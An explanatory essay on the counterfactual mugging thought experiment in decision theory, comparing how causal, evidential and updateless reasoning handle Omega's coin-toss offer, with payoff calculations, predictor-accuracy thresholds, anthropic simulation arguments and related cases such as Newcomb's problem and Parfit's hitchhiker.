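# Counterfactual Mugging with an Empirical Coin: How Learning the Outcome Can Cost an Agent Money

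## What happens in counterfactual mugging?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose under uncertainty. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100 and gives you nothing in return. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, provided you would have handed over the $100 on tails. You learn all this only after the coin has landed tails. People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about what to do. Some think you should pay anyway, and others think paying wastes $100. The puzzle challenges the common-sense view that an agent does best to act on everything it has learned. Here, an agent that does so can expect, before the toss, to end up with less money than one that doesn't.

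### The case and its stipulations

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a short forum post from March 2009, gives the standard version. Omega, a predictor that often appears in such puzzles, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin and that the coin came up tails. It says it had decided to ask you for $100 on tails, and to give you $10,000 on heads, but only if you would have agreed to pay the $100 on tails. The word "mugging" is a joke, since Omega makes no threat and lets you refuse. The word "counterfactual" refers to the reward, which you could have received only if the coin had come up heads.

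Nesov built the case so that the usual reasons for handing over money do not apply. You know Omega is honest, so you cannot refuse on the ground that the story is a swindle. Omega can also work out what you would do if it asked you, even when it never asks. Your answer changes nothing else in the world you are in, so paying brings no gratitude or later reward. The deal is unique and you will not meet Omega again, so you have no reason to build a reputation with it. You also had no notice. Nesov remarks that, with notice, you could have signed a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if you fail to pay Omega. Paying would then cost you less than refusing on tails, and Omega, foreseeing this, would reward you on heads. But you first hear of the game after the coin has landed. Nesov closes by asking whether giving up $100 for a benefit that is only counterfactual can be "an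 example of winning".

In the form of a tree, with the payoffs in dollars, the case looks like this:

```
Omega tosses a fair coin
|
|-- TAILS (probability 1/2): Omega asks you for $100
|     |-- you pay ........................... -100
|     |-- you refuse ........................    0
|
|-- HEADS (probability 1/2): Omega asks for nothing
      |-- you would have paid on tails ...... +10,000
      |-- you would have refused on tails ...    0
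```

You make only one decision in this tree, on the tails side. At the fork on the heads side, Omega decides whether to pay you based on what you would have done on tails, a branch you never reach if the coin lands heads. In most decision trees, the payoff at the end of a branch depends on what happened along that branch.

From here on, tails means the side on which Omega asks for the $100. Nesov's LessWrong post and the site's reference entry on the case use the same convention. Other writers reverse the labels. In Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which proposes a decision procedure for an artificial agent with access to its own source code, Omega asks on heads and may pay on tails, but the game is otherwise the same. Dai writes it as a short computer program in which the agent starts with $100. If Omega asks, the agent finishes with nothing if it pays and $100 if it refuses.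 If Omega doesn't ask, the agent finishes with $10,100 if Omega predicted payment and $100 if not. The agent's decision procedure therefore matters both when Omega asks and in Omega's prediction.

### How good a predictor Omega has to be

A payer and a refuser can be compared by expected value, the average of a gamble's payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A bet on a fair coin that wins $10 on heads and loses $4 on tails has an expected value of $3. Decision theorists usually use expected utility, where utility measures how much the agent values an outcome, but for sums like these, counting each dollar as one unit of utility, as Dai does, makes little difference. Before the toss, Omega's game has an expected value of $4,950 for someone who would pay and $0 for someone who would refuse.

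Those figures assume that Omega never errs, and the LessWrong entry describes it as a perfect predictor, but the puzzle also works with a far less accurate one. In Dai's version, with $100 at stake against $10,000, paying is the better course if Omega is over one percentage point more likely to predict payment for an agent who pays than for one who refuses. If Omega is equally accurate about both, it only has to be right more than 50.5% of the time. The problem therefore remains even if no being could foresee human choices perfectly, although the gain from paying is much smaller with a much worse predictor.

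The case also assumes that Omega is the only predictor who matters. In the *Counterfactual Mugging* comment thread, one reader invented a rival, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would refuse Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, you can expect $4,950 × (1 − *p*) if you are disposed to pay Omega and $10,000 × *p* if you are disposed to refuse, so the payer does better only when *p* is below about one third. Another reader replied that the case stipulates that you meet Omega, whereas No-mega is only a possibility. That seems right as a reading of Nesov's stipulations, but the example shows that the value of being a payer depends on which predictors one is likely to meet.

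### What kind of coin it is

Nesov added a postscript asking readers to assume that the coin is deterministic, so that it gives the same result in the overwhelming majority of worlds. These are the worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. Without this assumption, an agent who pays could take comfort that an equally real version of her in another branch receives $10,000 because of her choice. With it, the coin lands tails in nearly every world, so almost no version of her receives the money.

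One reader in the thread thought this was cheating, because Omega seemed to be calling a coin fair when the result was fixed in advance, and to be clever enough to predict a person but not a coin. The complaint confuses two senses of "fair". A coin whose starting position and spin determine how it will land can still be fair to you, in the sense that nothing you know favours either side. But as a second reader pointed out, Omega must have decided to make the bet in a way that did not depend on any advance knowledge of the coin. If Omega offered the game only when it foresaw tails, there would never have been a real chance of $10,000, and a disposition to pay would only lose money, even as judged before the toss.

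This kind of coin is *empirical* because its result is a physical fact that you could not have worked out by reasoning alone. This is true even if physics is deterministic, because you would still need to measure the coin and the hand that threw it. A variant on LessWrong replaces the toss with the 10,000th digit of pi, which is a logical coin because anyone with enough patience could calculate it without measuring anything.

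### An older version, and one without a mugger

The idea is older than Nesov's post. A commenter on the post quotes the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who in 2007 described a case he got from Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Each day, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god on the road. She can give the beggar a penny or keep it. A god gives her a gold coin if, and only if, she would have given a penny had she met a beggar instead. A traveller who cares only for herself seems to have no reason to give the penny when she meets a beggar. Von Korff's rule was to plan all your future decisions now, in whatever way maximises your expected utility now, and then stick to the plan, which means she should give the penny. Easwaran found it very odd to behave like this, though he granted that it seemed the best overall plan for someone who does not yet know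 whom she will meet.

The commenter says that Korff "reinvents" counterfactual mugging, but Korff's version came first if the quotation is accurate. The penny and the gold coin correspond to the $100 and the $10,000, and the chance meeting corresponds to the coin toss. The one substantive difference is that Korff's traveller walks the road every day. Korff observed that if people got their food only in this way, everyone would see the generous doing well and generosity would spread. This reasoning applies only if the game recurs, so Nesov's case is harder because he stipulates that you will never see Omega again.

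*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, credits counterfactual mugging to Nesov and describes an equivalent card game in which nobody plays tricks, which suggests that the puzzle doesn't depend on the oddity of Omega. Alice draws a card that is either high or low and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob's own penalties make it best for him to answer honestly, and he knows how Alice thinks. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing, since Bob will then set *p* to zero. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob can infer that a card she doesn't show is high. She then loses a full dollar on a high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents every time.

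When Alice holds a low card, she is in the same position as you are when Omega asks for money. Keeping quiet costs her 25 cents for certain, and would have helped her only if she had drawn a high card, by reducing her loss from a dollar to 25 cents. According to the LessWrong entry, Scott Garrabrant, who devised the game, prefers it to the original because Omega's offer feels like an attempt to trick you. Alice creates her own predicament by having something she wants to hide.

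### The terms of the dispute

To *update* is to replace your old probabilities with those conditional on what you have learned. Omega asks for the money only on tails, so the probability of tails given that it has asked is (1 × ½) ÷ ½ = 1. An *updating agent* always chooses by its updated probabilities. Judgements made with the old probabilities are *ex ante*, and those made with the updated ones are *ex post*. Ex ante, heads and tails are equally likely, but ex post the coin is certain to have landed tails, so you cannot receive the $10,000.

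You had not heard of the game before the toss, so judging the case ex ante means asking what would have looked best to someone who knew the rules but not the result. A reader in the thread overlooked this limit on knowledge when he proposed doing whatever his past self would have committed to "given perfect knowledge". He then saw that perfect knowledge would include how the coin was going to land.

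A *policy* is a rule that specifies what to do for each possible observation. The two relevant policies in Nesov's game are "if asked, pay" and "if asked, refuse". An act is what you do once you have been asked, whereas you have a policy for being asked even if the coin lands heads. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the question of whether to update can arise only in models in which the agent chooses a conditional policy. If each player moves once without observing anything, there is nothing to update on, so agents that update and agents that don't will choose alike.

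Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick brought into philosophy in 1969, is the usual way to distinguish the two theories of rational choice that come up throughout the debate. A clear box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor predicted that you would take only the closed box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), you should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The contents are already settled, so you should take both boxes, which gets you $1,000 more whatever the closed box holds. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), you should choose the act that would be the best news. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, your expected payoff is $990,000 given that you take only the closed box and $11,000 given that you take both, so you should take only the closed box.

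According to the LessWrong entry, both theories refuse to pay when Omega asks for the $100. The entry also reports general agreement that anyone who can commit to paying before the toss should do so. The remaining dispute is about whether to pay if, as in this case, you never had the chance to commit.

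## Why does an agent that updates on the coin refuse, and what does it lose?

An updating agent refuses Omega because, when it decides, it is already certain that the coin landed tails, and Omega pays the $10,000 only on heads. CDT and EDT agents both reason this way. The EDT agent's refusal is more surprising, because in Newcomb's problem an EDT agent gives up a sure $1,000 on the basis of what a predictor has probably foreseen.

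### The choice after tails

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) write each theory as a formula. *V* is the value of the outcome, *x* is what the agent has observed, *a* is an act available to it, E is expected value, and the bar means "given".

```
EDT: choose the act a with the highest  E(V | x, a)
CDT: choose the act a with the highest  E(V | do(a), x)
```

The expression do(*a*), from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that the agent imagines setting its act to *a*, recalculates everything the act would cause, and leaves the rest of the world as it was. The theories therefore treat the act differently, but both take the observation *x* as given. In counterfactual mugging, *x* is the news that the coin landed tails and that Omega wants $100.

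A CDT agent refuses because paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. Paying can't change the coin, which has already landed, and it can't cause Omega to pay out, because Omega never pays on tails. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent doesn't know whether the closed box is full. Here it has no such uncertainty, because Omega's conclusion about the agent doesn't affect the payoffs on tails.

An EDT agent takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem because doing so is evidence that the box is full. That works only because the agent doesn't know what is in it. An act can be evidence about something that is still in doubt, but no evidence can move a probability that already stands at zero. Once the agent has learned that the coin fell tails, the probability of heads is zero given that it pays, and also zero given that it refuses:

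```
E(V | tails, pay)    = 0 × 10,000 + 1 × (−100) = −100
E(V | tails, refuse) = 0 × 0      + 1 × 0      =    0
```

Paying would still be evidence of something. It would suggest that Omega, had the coin landed heads, would have predicted payment and sent the $10,000. But an EDT agent weights each outcome by its probability, and the outcome in which the money arrives now has no weight. (An agent that suspected it might be a simulation, run by Omega in order to make its prediction, could not be so certain of tails.)

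In a variant of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000 and its choice no longer gives it any evidence about the contents. The predictor's reliability and the sums of money are the same as in the original problem, so the agent's choice changes only because it has seen the contents. Counterfactual mugging is similar, because Omega announces the result of the toss before asking for anything.

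### The same choice before the toss

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, allow the earlier standpoint of an ex ante judgement to be hypothetical, as it has to be in Nesov's case. From that standpoint both sides of the coin count, and the sum, which Nesov gives in *Counterfactual Mugging*, is as follows:

```
Pay if asked:     0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950
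Refuse if asked:  0.5 × 0      + 0.5 × 0      = $0
```

The result doesn't depend on the coin being fair or on the particular sums. Suppose the coin lands tails with probability *t*, Omega asks for *c* on tails, and the reward on heads is *r*. The expected value of being a payer is then (1 − *t*)*r* − *tc*, which is positive whenever *t* is less than *r*/(*r* + *c*). With a fair coin, the reward only has to be larger than the payment, so a payer who gives $100 on tails and receives $101 on heads gains 50 cents on average. With Nesov's sums, the payer gains on average if the coin lands tails less than about 99.01% of the time. At 99%, for example, the average gain is $1, since 0.01 × 10,000 − 0.99 × 100 = 1.

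After tails, only the payment matters to the updating agent. It compares −*c* with 0, so it would refuse to pay a single cent, even if the reward on heads had been a billion dollars.

A cautious agent would also nearly always prefer to be a payer. Suppose its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, so that each doubling matters equally and losing a sum hurts more than gaining the same sum helps. If its wealth is *W*, it prefers to be a payer when (*W* − 100)(*W* + 10,000) is greater than *W*², which holds when *W* is above about $101. By this measure, it would prefer to be a refuser only if the $100 were nearly everything it owned.

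An EDT agent choosing its policy before the toss would prefer to pay, because adopting that policy is evidence that Omega will predict payment. A CDT agent would prefer to pay only if adopting the policy helped to cause the prediction. In Nesov's case it would, since a contract signed in advance would change what Omega foresees. But Cooper and colleagues point out that what CDT recommends can depend on how the predictor works and on how early a standpoint one takes. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth. From any standpoint after the birth, a CDT agent still takes both boxes, because nothing it does can alter the DNA. If Omega worked the same way, a CDT agent would refuse both before and after the toss, although people with a payer's DNA would still do better on average. The rest of this discussion assumes that Omega's prediction responds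 to whatever the agent has resolved to do.

### When Omega makes mistakes

So far Omega has always been right. Suppose instead that it predicts correctly with probability *q*, and that it is equally accurate about payers and refusers. On tails nothing changes, since Omega asks everyone and the payer loses $100. On heads, a payer now gets the $10,000 only with probability *q*, while a refuser gets it with probability 1 − *q*, whenever Omega mistakes her for a payer. With a fair coin the two policies are worth:

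```
Pay:     0.5 × q × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100  = 5,000q − 50
Refuse:  0.5 × (1 − q) × 10,000        = 5,000 − 5,000q
```

Paying is better when 5,000*q* − 50 > 5,000 − 5,000*q*, which simplifies to *q* > 0.505, the same threshold as in Dai's version.

| Omega's accuracy | Expected value of paying | Expected value of refusing | Advantage of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4,950 | $0 | $4,950 |
| 99% | $4,900 | $50 | $4,850 |
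| 75% | $3,700 | $1,250 | $2,450 |
| 50.5% | $2,475 | $2,475 | $0 |
| 50% | $2,450 | $2,500 | −$50 |

At 50% accuracy, Omega's prediction has no connection with what the agent would do, so payers and refusers are equally likely to collect on heads. Paying $100 on tails therefore gains the payer nothing and costs $50 on average, as the last row shows. For other coins and sums, paying is better when *q* is greater than ½ + *tc*/(2(1 − *t*)*r*). A coin that lands tails 90% of the time raises the threshold to 54.5%, and one that lands tails 99% of the time raises it to 99.5%, where paying is better only if the predictor is nearly perfect.

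Newcomb's problem has a similarly low break-even accuracy, 50.05%. Cooper and colleagues find that when the predictor is right 75% of the time, taking only the closed box is worth $750,000 on average, against $251,000 for taking both. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call it a common misconception that such problems arise only with perfect predictors. Their example is an artificial agent dealing with its own programmers, who know how it works and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

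An agent might also hope to do better by hedging, for example by rolling a die to decide whether to pay. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a paper on learning agents that have to cope with uncertain environments, gives a rule for Newcomb's problem that covers this. A predictor with accuracy *q* reads the agent's policy, and if the agent would take one box with probability *p*, it predicts one box with probability *p*(2*q* − 1) + (1 − *q*). If Omega follows the same rule about paying, the expected value of paying with probability *p* is:

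```
5,000 × [p(2q − 1) + (1 − q)] − 50p
  = 5,000(1 − q) + p(10,000q − 5,050)
```

For any fixed accuracy *q*, the expected payoff is a straight line in *p*, the probability of paying. It rises with *p* if *q* is above 0.505 and falls if *q* is below, so the best policy is either to always pay or to never pay. At exactly 0.505, the choice of *p* makes no difference. Against a perfect Omega, an agent that pays half the time gets $2,475, half the benefit of always paying.

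Omega's accuracy matters in all these sums because they are done before the toss. Once an updating agent learns that the coin landed tails, accuracy no longer affects its calculation, because paying loses it $100 whether Omega predicts perfectly or guesses.

### How the preference reverses

Before the toss the agent would rather be a payer, and after tails it would rather refuse. If *h* is the probability the agent gives to heads, and Omega doesn't err, the expected advantage of paying over refusing is 10,000*h* − 100(1 − *h*), or 10,100*h* − 100. This is $4,950 before the toss, when *h* is one half, and −$100 after tails, when *h* is zero. The agent's preference changes only because *h* does, since it values the money the same throughout.

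The agent also hasn't made a mistake about *h*, since Omega's request rules out heads. People often go back on their plans because their wants have changed, as when someone decides at breakfast to skip dessert but has an appetite for it by dinner and orders it. The updating agent wants as much money as it can get both before and after the toss, and it uses the same rule for choosing both times.

An agent can be almost sure it will have to hand over the $100 and still rightly want to be a payer, by its own beliefs at that moment. Consider a case where the coin has landed out of sight, Omega has yet to make its prediction, and the agent can still settle its policy. If a witness who is right 90% of the time says the coin fell tails, the agent's probability for heads, *h*, drops to 0.1, and being a payer is still worth $910 in expectation. If the witness is right 99% of the time, it is worth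 $1. The expected value becomes negative only when *h* falls below 1/101, a little under 1%.

Before the toss, an updating agent that knows it would otherwise refuse should be willing to spend up to $4,950 on a device that forces it to pay. After tails, it should be willing to spend up to $100 to have the device removed. The agent can foresee this change of mind as well as Omega can, but without the device it will still act on the calculation it makes after tails.

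The same kind of reversal can lead an updating agent to pay when it would have done better as a refuser. Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent that trades stocks and a researcher who has obtained its source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million, unless the agent sends $100 million within a day. The researcher releases the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, whereas an agent that would have refused never receives the threat. The reversal comes from treating an event that depended on a prediction of one's choice as settled when one makes the choice, whether the best policy beforehand is to pay or,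 as here, to refuse.

### What "loses" means

The updating agent loses in the sense that, by the beliefs it held or would have held before the toss, its expected result was $0 when it could have been $4,950. With a perfect Omega, it neither pays nor receives anything, so it finishes where it started whichever way the coin lands. On tails, the only side on which anyone has to decide, it ends up $100 better off than an agent that pays. On heads, it ends up $10,000 worse off.

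The loss is easier to see in some other cases, such as Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents would both keep the $1,000, because they would already have been rescued. Since they know this about themselves, they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them in the desert. They end up with the worse result in the actual world.

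In counterfactual mugging, nobody could observe the refuser's loss after tails. The LessWrong entry on the case calls Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker "all-upside" cases, in which the policy chosen in advance gives a better result in the agent's own situation. It calls counterfactual mugging a "mixed-upside" case, in which the benefit goes to another possible self. This makes the charge against the refuser weaker than the charge against the hitchhiker who won't pay, because the hitchhiker is left in the desert while the refuser gets the best result available after tails.

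The $4,950 expected loss from refusing measures what the policy of paying is worth to an agent that doesn't know how the coin landed. An agent can have an excellent policy by that measure and still be in a world where the policy only loses money. Imagining many players can make the expected loss look more tangible than it is. If a thousand payers each met Omega with a separate fair coin, about 500 would lose $100 and about 500 would gain $10,000, so the group would finish around $4.95 million richer than a thousand refusers. But if one coin decided the outcome for all of them and landed tails, every payer would finish $100 poorer than every refuser. Nesov's postscript about the deterministic coin puts his case closer to the second arrangement.

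An EDT agent would also pay if it had to decide without learning how the coin fell, and its expected gain would be $4,950. Learning the result for free lowers that expectation to zero, which seems to conflict with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of a choice.

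## Could an agent that updates still have a reason to pay?

The updating agent refuses to pay because it is certain the coin landed tails and cares only about the money it will have in that case. An agent that updates on everything it learns might still have a reason to pay if it doubted that Omega's request proves the coin landed tails, or if it valued the money Omega would have paid out on heads.

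### You might be the prediction

Omega has to find out what you would do on tails. It could simulate you in enough detail that the copy thinks and chooses as you do, then tell the copy that the coin landed tails. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, points out that such a simulation would not serve its purpose if you could tell whether you were in it. So when Omega asks you for $100, you can't rule out being the copy. Philosophers use the term "self-locating beliefs" for beliefs about which of several indistinguishable positions you occupy.

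Suppose Omega runs one simulation, and only on heads, since on tails it can ask the real person. Anyone who hears the request is either the real person on tails or the copy on heads. The coin is fair and exactly one person hears the request on each side, so each position has a probability of one half. If the real person pays, she loses $100, and if the copy pays, Omega gives the real person $10,000. Paying is therefore worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950, and refusing is worth $0.

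The agent reaches the ex ante figures without ignoring evidence, because the request was just as likely on heads as on tails. Even a CDT agent can accept this calculation, since the copy's payment helps to cause Omega's payout. The agent doesn't need to think it is equally likely to be the copy or the original. If *s* is its credence in being the copy, paying is better when 10,000*s* > 100(1 − *s*), which is true for any *s* above 1/101, or just under 1%.

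But the copy never gets the $10,000. If each person who hears the request cares only about what she receives, the real person loses $100 by paying, the copy gains nothing, and paying has an expected value of −$50. The argument needs an agent whose preferences don't depend on which of the two it is, so that the copy wants the real person to be rich. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, an essay on why someone might act as an updateless agent would, starts from preferences of this kind but raises other difficulties with the simulation argument. Omega might save effort by running a rough simulation that doesn't always choose as you would. Or it might simulate someone who reasons exactly as you do but has a different goal. If you want paperclips and the copy wants staplers, Omega still learns how you make decisions, but neither of you would gain anything you value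 from the other's payment.

The same essay remarks that the argument subtly breaks the assumption that Omega is honest. On heads, Omega falsely tells the copy that the coin landed tails. If Omega is honest with copies too, anyone who hears "tails" can be certain of it. Nesov also stipulates, in *Counterfactual Mugging*, that nothing else in reality will change whatever you do, which is false for a copy whose answer releases $10,000. One could reply that both stipulations apply only to the real person, but then a listener can't rely on them until she knows that she is the real person.

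### How to count the copies

The probabilities are harder to settle if Omega runs its simulation before the toss, when it doesn't yet know whether it will need the answer. Both the copy and the real person then hear the request on tails, but only the copy hears it on heads. Cooper and colleagues discuss two ways of dividing credence in such cases. Under *halfing*, heads and tails each keep a probability of one half, split equally among the people who hear the request on that side. The copy on heads therefore gets one half, and the copy and the real person on tails get a quarter each. Under *thirding*, each of these three positions gets credence in proportion to the expected number of people in it, so each gets one third.

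A CDT agent counts the $100 only if it is the real person, because the copy's payment on tails has no effect. An EDT agent counts it wherever it is on tails, because if the copy pays, that is evidence that the real person will pay too. For a payment of $100, and an agent that wants the real person to be rich, these rules give the following:

| | Credence in heads | Value of paying for a prize *r* | Pays if the prize is above |
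|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, before the toss | 1/2 | *r*/2 − 50 | $100 |
| CDT with thirding | 1/3 | *r*/3 − 33.33 | $100 |
| CDT with halfing | 1/2 | *r*/2 − 25 | $50 |
| EDT with thirding | 1/3 | *r*/3 − 66.67 | $200 |
| EDT with halfing | 1/2 | *r*/2 − 50 | $100 |

At Nesov's stakes all four agents pay, but at smaller stakes two of them depart from the ex ante best policy. A CDT agent that uses halfing would pay $100 for an even chance of $75, and an EDT agent that uses thirding would turn down an even chance of $150. The simulation argument can justify paying in the original case, but it matches the ex ante best policy at all stakes only for a CDT agent that uses thirding or an EDT agent that uses halfing.

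### A predictor that doesn't simulate

Omega might not simulate anyone. It could predict your choice by scanning your brain and proving a theorem about what you will do, or from having known you for forty years. If you know this, you know you aren't a simulated copy, so your probability of heads goes back to zero and paying is worth −$100 again, even though Omega's accuracy and the payoffs haven't changed. A CDT agent may accept this, since it already treats a predictor that reads its DNA differently from one that responds to its resolutions. But the simulation argument is too narrow to explain why paying would be right in general.

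Cooper and colleagues consider the bolder idea that you should give some credence to being the prediction even when it isn't a simulation. The suggested justification is that whether you identify with something should depend only on how it behaves, and a perfect prediction of your choice always matches your choice. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that gives equal credence to being the prediction and being the real chooser finds that taking only the closed box is better by $499,500 in expectation. If it is the prediction, it causes the box to be filled, and if it is the real chooser, it gives up only $1,000.

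In their paper, they ask how far CDT can get in this way. They describe a decision problem as an agent with a policy, plus other parts of the world whose behaviour is a function of that policy. They call these parts dependants, and examples include an accurate predictor and a twin who thinks like the agent. A policy passes the test for CDT if an agent that expects to follow it could not do better by departing from it at any single choice. They then look for self-locating beliefs under which the ex ante best policy passes.

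If a dependant behaves as though it had sampled the agent's choice a fixed number of times and responded to the results, the problem can be rewritten with simulations, and every ex ante best policy then passes for a CDT agent that uses thirding. Many forms of dependence don't fit that description, so Cooper and colleagues construct a more general rule, *Generalised Generalised Thirding*, which requires only that the dependant's behaviour vary smoothly (differentiably) with the agent's policy. The rule gives more credence to being a dependant the more strongly that dependant responds to small changes in the policy, and it doesn't assume any copies of the agent. Cooper and colleagues prove that the ex ante best policy passes under this rule too.

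Other policies can also pass. In one of their examples, a woman faces a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who has to make the same choice twice with no memory of the first. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.88 is best ex ante, and it passes. But never cooperating also passes, and so does cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy available. So in general, CDT with these beliefs permits the best policy but doesn't require it.

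Counterfactual mugging fits their set-up, and here the result is stronger. The agent has one choice, which it makes after one observation, and an appendix extends the theorem to agents that could observe several different things. The two positions are the real request on tails and Omega's prediction on heads. Suppose Omega has accuracy *q* and treats agents that randomise by the linear rule described earlier, so that the dependence is smooth. Then one set of beliefs that the general rule allows gives each position a credence of one half. If the agent is the prediction, choosing to pay raises the chance that Omega predicts payment from 1 − *q* to *q*:

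```
Advantage of paying = 0.5 × (2q − 1) × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100
                    = 10,000q − 5,050
```

This is positive when *q* is above 50.5%, the same threshold as before the toss. Because the ex ante payoff is linear in the probability of paying, always paying is the only policy that passes when Omega is more accurate than that.

The difficulty is that, after an honest Omega has announced tails, the agent must still give a probability of one half to being a prediction that Omega makes on heads. Cooper and colleagues deliberately allow beliefs that cover positions whose occupants would naturally have different observations, because an agent that considers only positions matching its own evidence can miss the ex ante best policy. This can happen even in a prisoner's dilemma between twins who wear shoes of different colours. But an agent that keeps heads at one half after learning of tails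 isn't updating in the ordinary sense. Their result covers counterfactual mugging mathematically and shows that some beliefs would lead a CDT agent to pay. The case for holding those beliefs still depends on the claim that you should identify with anything that behaves as you do.

The theorems don't apply when Omega's reward jumps at some probability of paying. For example, Omega might reward only people who are certain to pay, and give nothing to someone who would pay 99.9% of the time. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with a jump, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes the ex ante best policy pass. By a reasonable theory they mean, roughly, one that gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, and none to positions that can't occur.

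### Should beliefs be chosen to suit a decision theory?

DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, objects to choosing beliefs because they lead to good decisions, as people do when they reject thirding, or a related rule, because it works badly with EDT. As the table of prizes shows, EDT gives the ex ante best choices with halfing, and CDT gives them with thirding. By this reasoning, someone unsure which theory is right would have to let that uncertainty determine how much to update. The right beliefs would also depend on whether the agent is selfish, since the case against EDT with thirding assumes that the agent cares about its copies. DiGiovanni finds this bizarre, and says he can think of no other domain in which beliefs about the world should depend on one's uncertainty about how to act.

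He also answers the objection that a bookmaker could guarantee a loss for an EDT agent with thirding. He uses a pair of bets from Briggs (2010), with Briggs's margin set at ten cents. Scientists will wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she won't remember the first waking. On Sunday, before the toss, she can bet to win $15.20 on heads and lose $14.90 on tails. At each waking, she can bet to lose $19.90 on heads and win $5.10 on tails. Because she is a thirder, she gives tails a probability of two thirds when she wakes. Because she follows EDT, she counts the winnings on tails twice, since taking the bet on one day is evidence that she takes it on the other. Both bets look good when she is offered them, but if she takes both, she loses $4.70 however the coin lands.

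DiGiovanni denies that such an agent really suffers a sure loss, because Beauty would refuse the combination of bets if she could commit on Sunday. If she hasn't committed, the second bet is favourable given her beliefs when she wakes, and he sees no reason for her to choose as though it were still Sunday. He compares this with the view that an agent should commit to paying Omega if it gets the chance, but should not pay if it is "born into" the problem. He says that the world in which the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist".

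His objection is strongest when Omega doesn't simulate you. If you know that Omega runs a copy of you on heads, a credence of one half that you are the copy follows from counting the people who hear the request, even if you have no views on decision theory. If you know that there is no copy, it is much harder to justify that credence without starting from wanting to pay.

### Caring about what happens on heads

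An agent could also be certain that it is the real person and that the coin landed tails, and pay because it values what would have happened on heads. Let *w* be the weight that it gives to a dollar there, compared with a dollar in the world it is in. Paying is then worth 10,000*w* − 100, which is positive when *w* is above 0.01. The weight it needs depends on the prize:

| Prize on heads | Paying is better if *w* is above |
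|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.01 |
| $1,000 | 0.10 |
| $200 | 0.50 |
| $101 | 0.99 |

At Nesov's stakes, an agent that cares one fiftieth as much about heads as about tails has enough reason to pay. With a prize of $101, it would have to care almost equally about both. An agent that cares half as much about heads would still refuse to pay when the prize is between $100 and $200, even though those games were worth playing before the coin was tossed.

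This agent has fully updated its beliefs and gives heads a probability of zero. The weight *w* comes from its preferences. But the reasoning doesn't work for an orthodox CDT agent, as *Disentangling four motivations* observes. Paying on tails doesn't cause anything to happen on heads, so however much a CDT agent cares about what happens on heads, it will think it can't affect the $10,000. For an EDT agent, paying is evidence about what Omega would have predicted, and this preference gives the agent a reason to care about that evidence.

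An agent might care about the heads world because it believes that world is real, as it might be on the many-worlds interpretation. Nesov added his postscript about the deterministic coin to rule out this reason. If the agent cares about worlds in proportion to how many there are, and heads comes up in a fraction *f* of them, then *w* is *f*/(1 − *f*). Paying is better only when *f* is above 1/101, so the postscript rules out this reason if more than about 99% of worlds have tails. An agent could instead care about the heads world while believing that it doesn't exist. With a logical coin, *Disentangling four motivations* regards such a preference as nonsensical, since no possible world has a different digit of pi.

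Preferences of this kind give a reason to pay only to people who already have them. DiGiovanni told a reader of his essay that he doesn't care about counterfactual worlds when the real one has problems of its own, and nothing in the set-up of counterfactual mugging shows that he is mistaken. *Disentangling four motivations* also describes caring about counterfactual worlds as one way of saying what it is to be updateless. In Nesov's game, an EDT agent with a weight of 1 makes the same choice as someone who judges by the beliefs held before the toss. The preference may therefore only restate the verdict that paying is right, rather than explain it.

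### Meeting Omega again

Paying seems much more natural if the game is repeated, as a reader in the *Counterfactual Mugging* thread remarked. A single heads would cover a hundred payments, so over ten games with a perfect Omega, a payer ends up behind only if the coin lands tails every time, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

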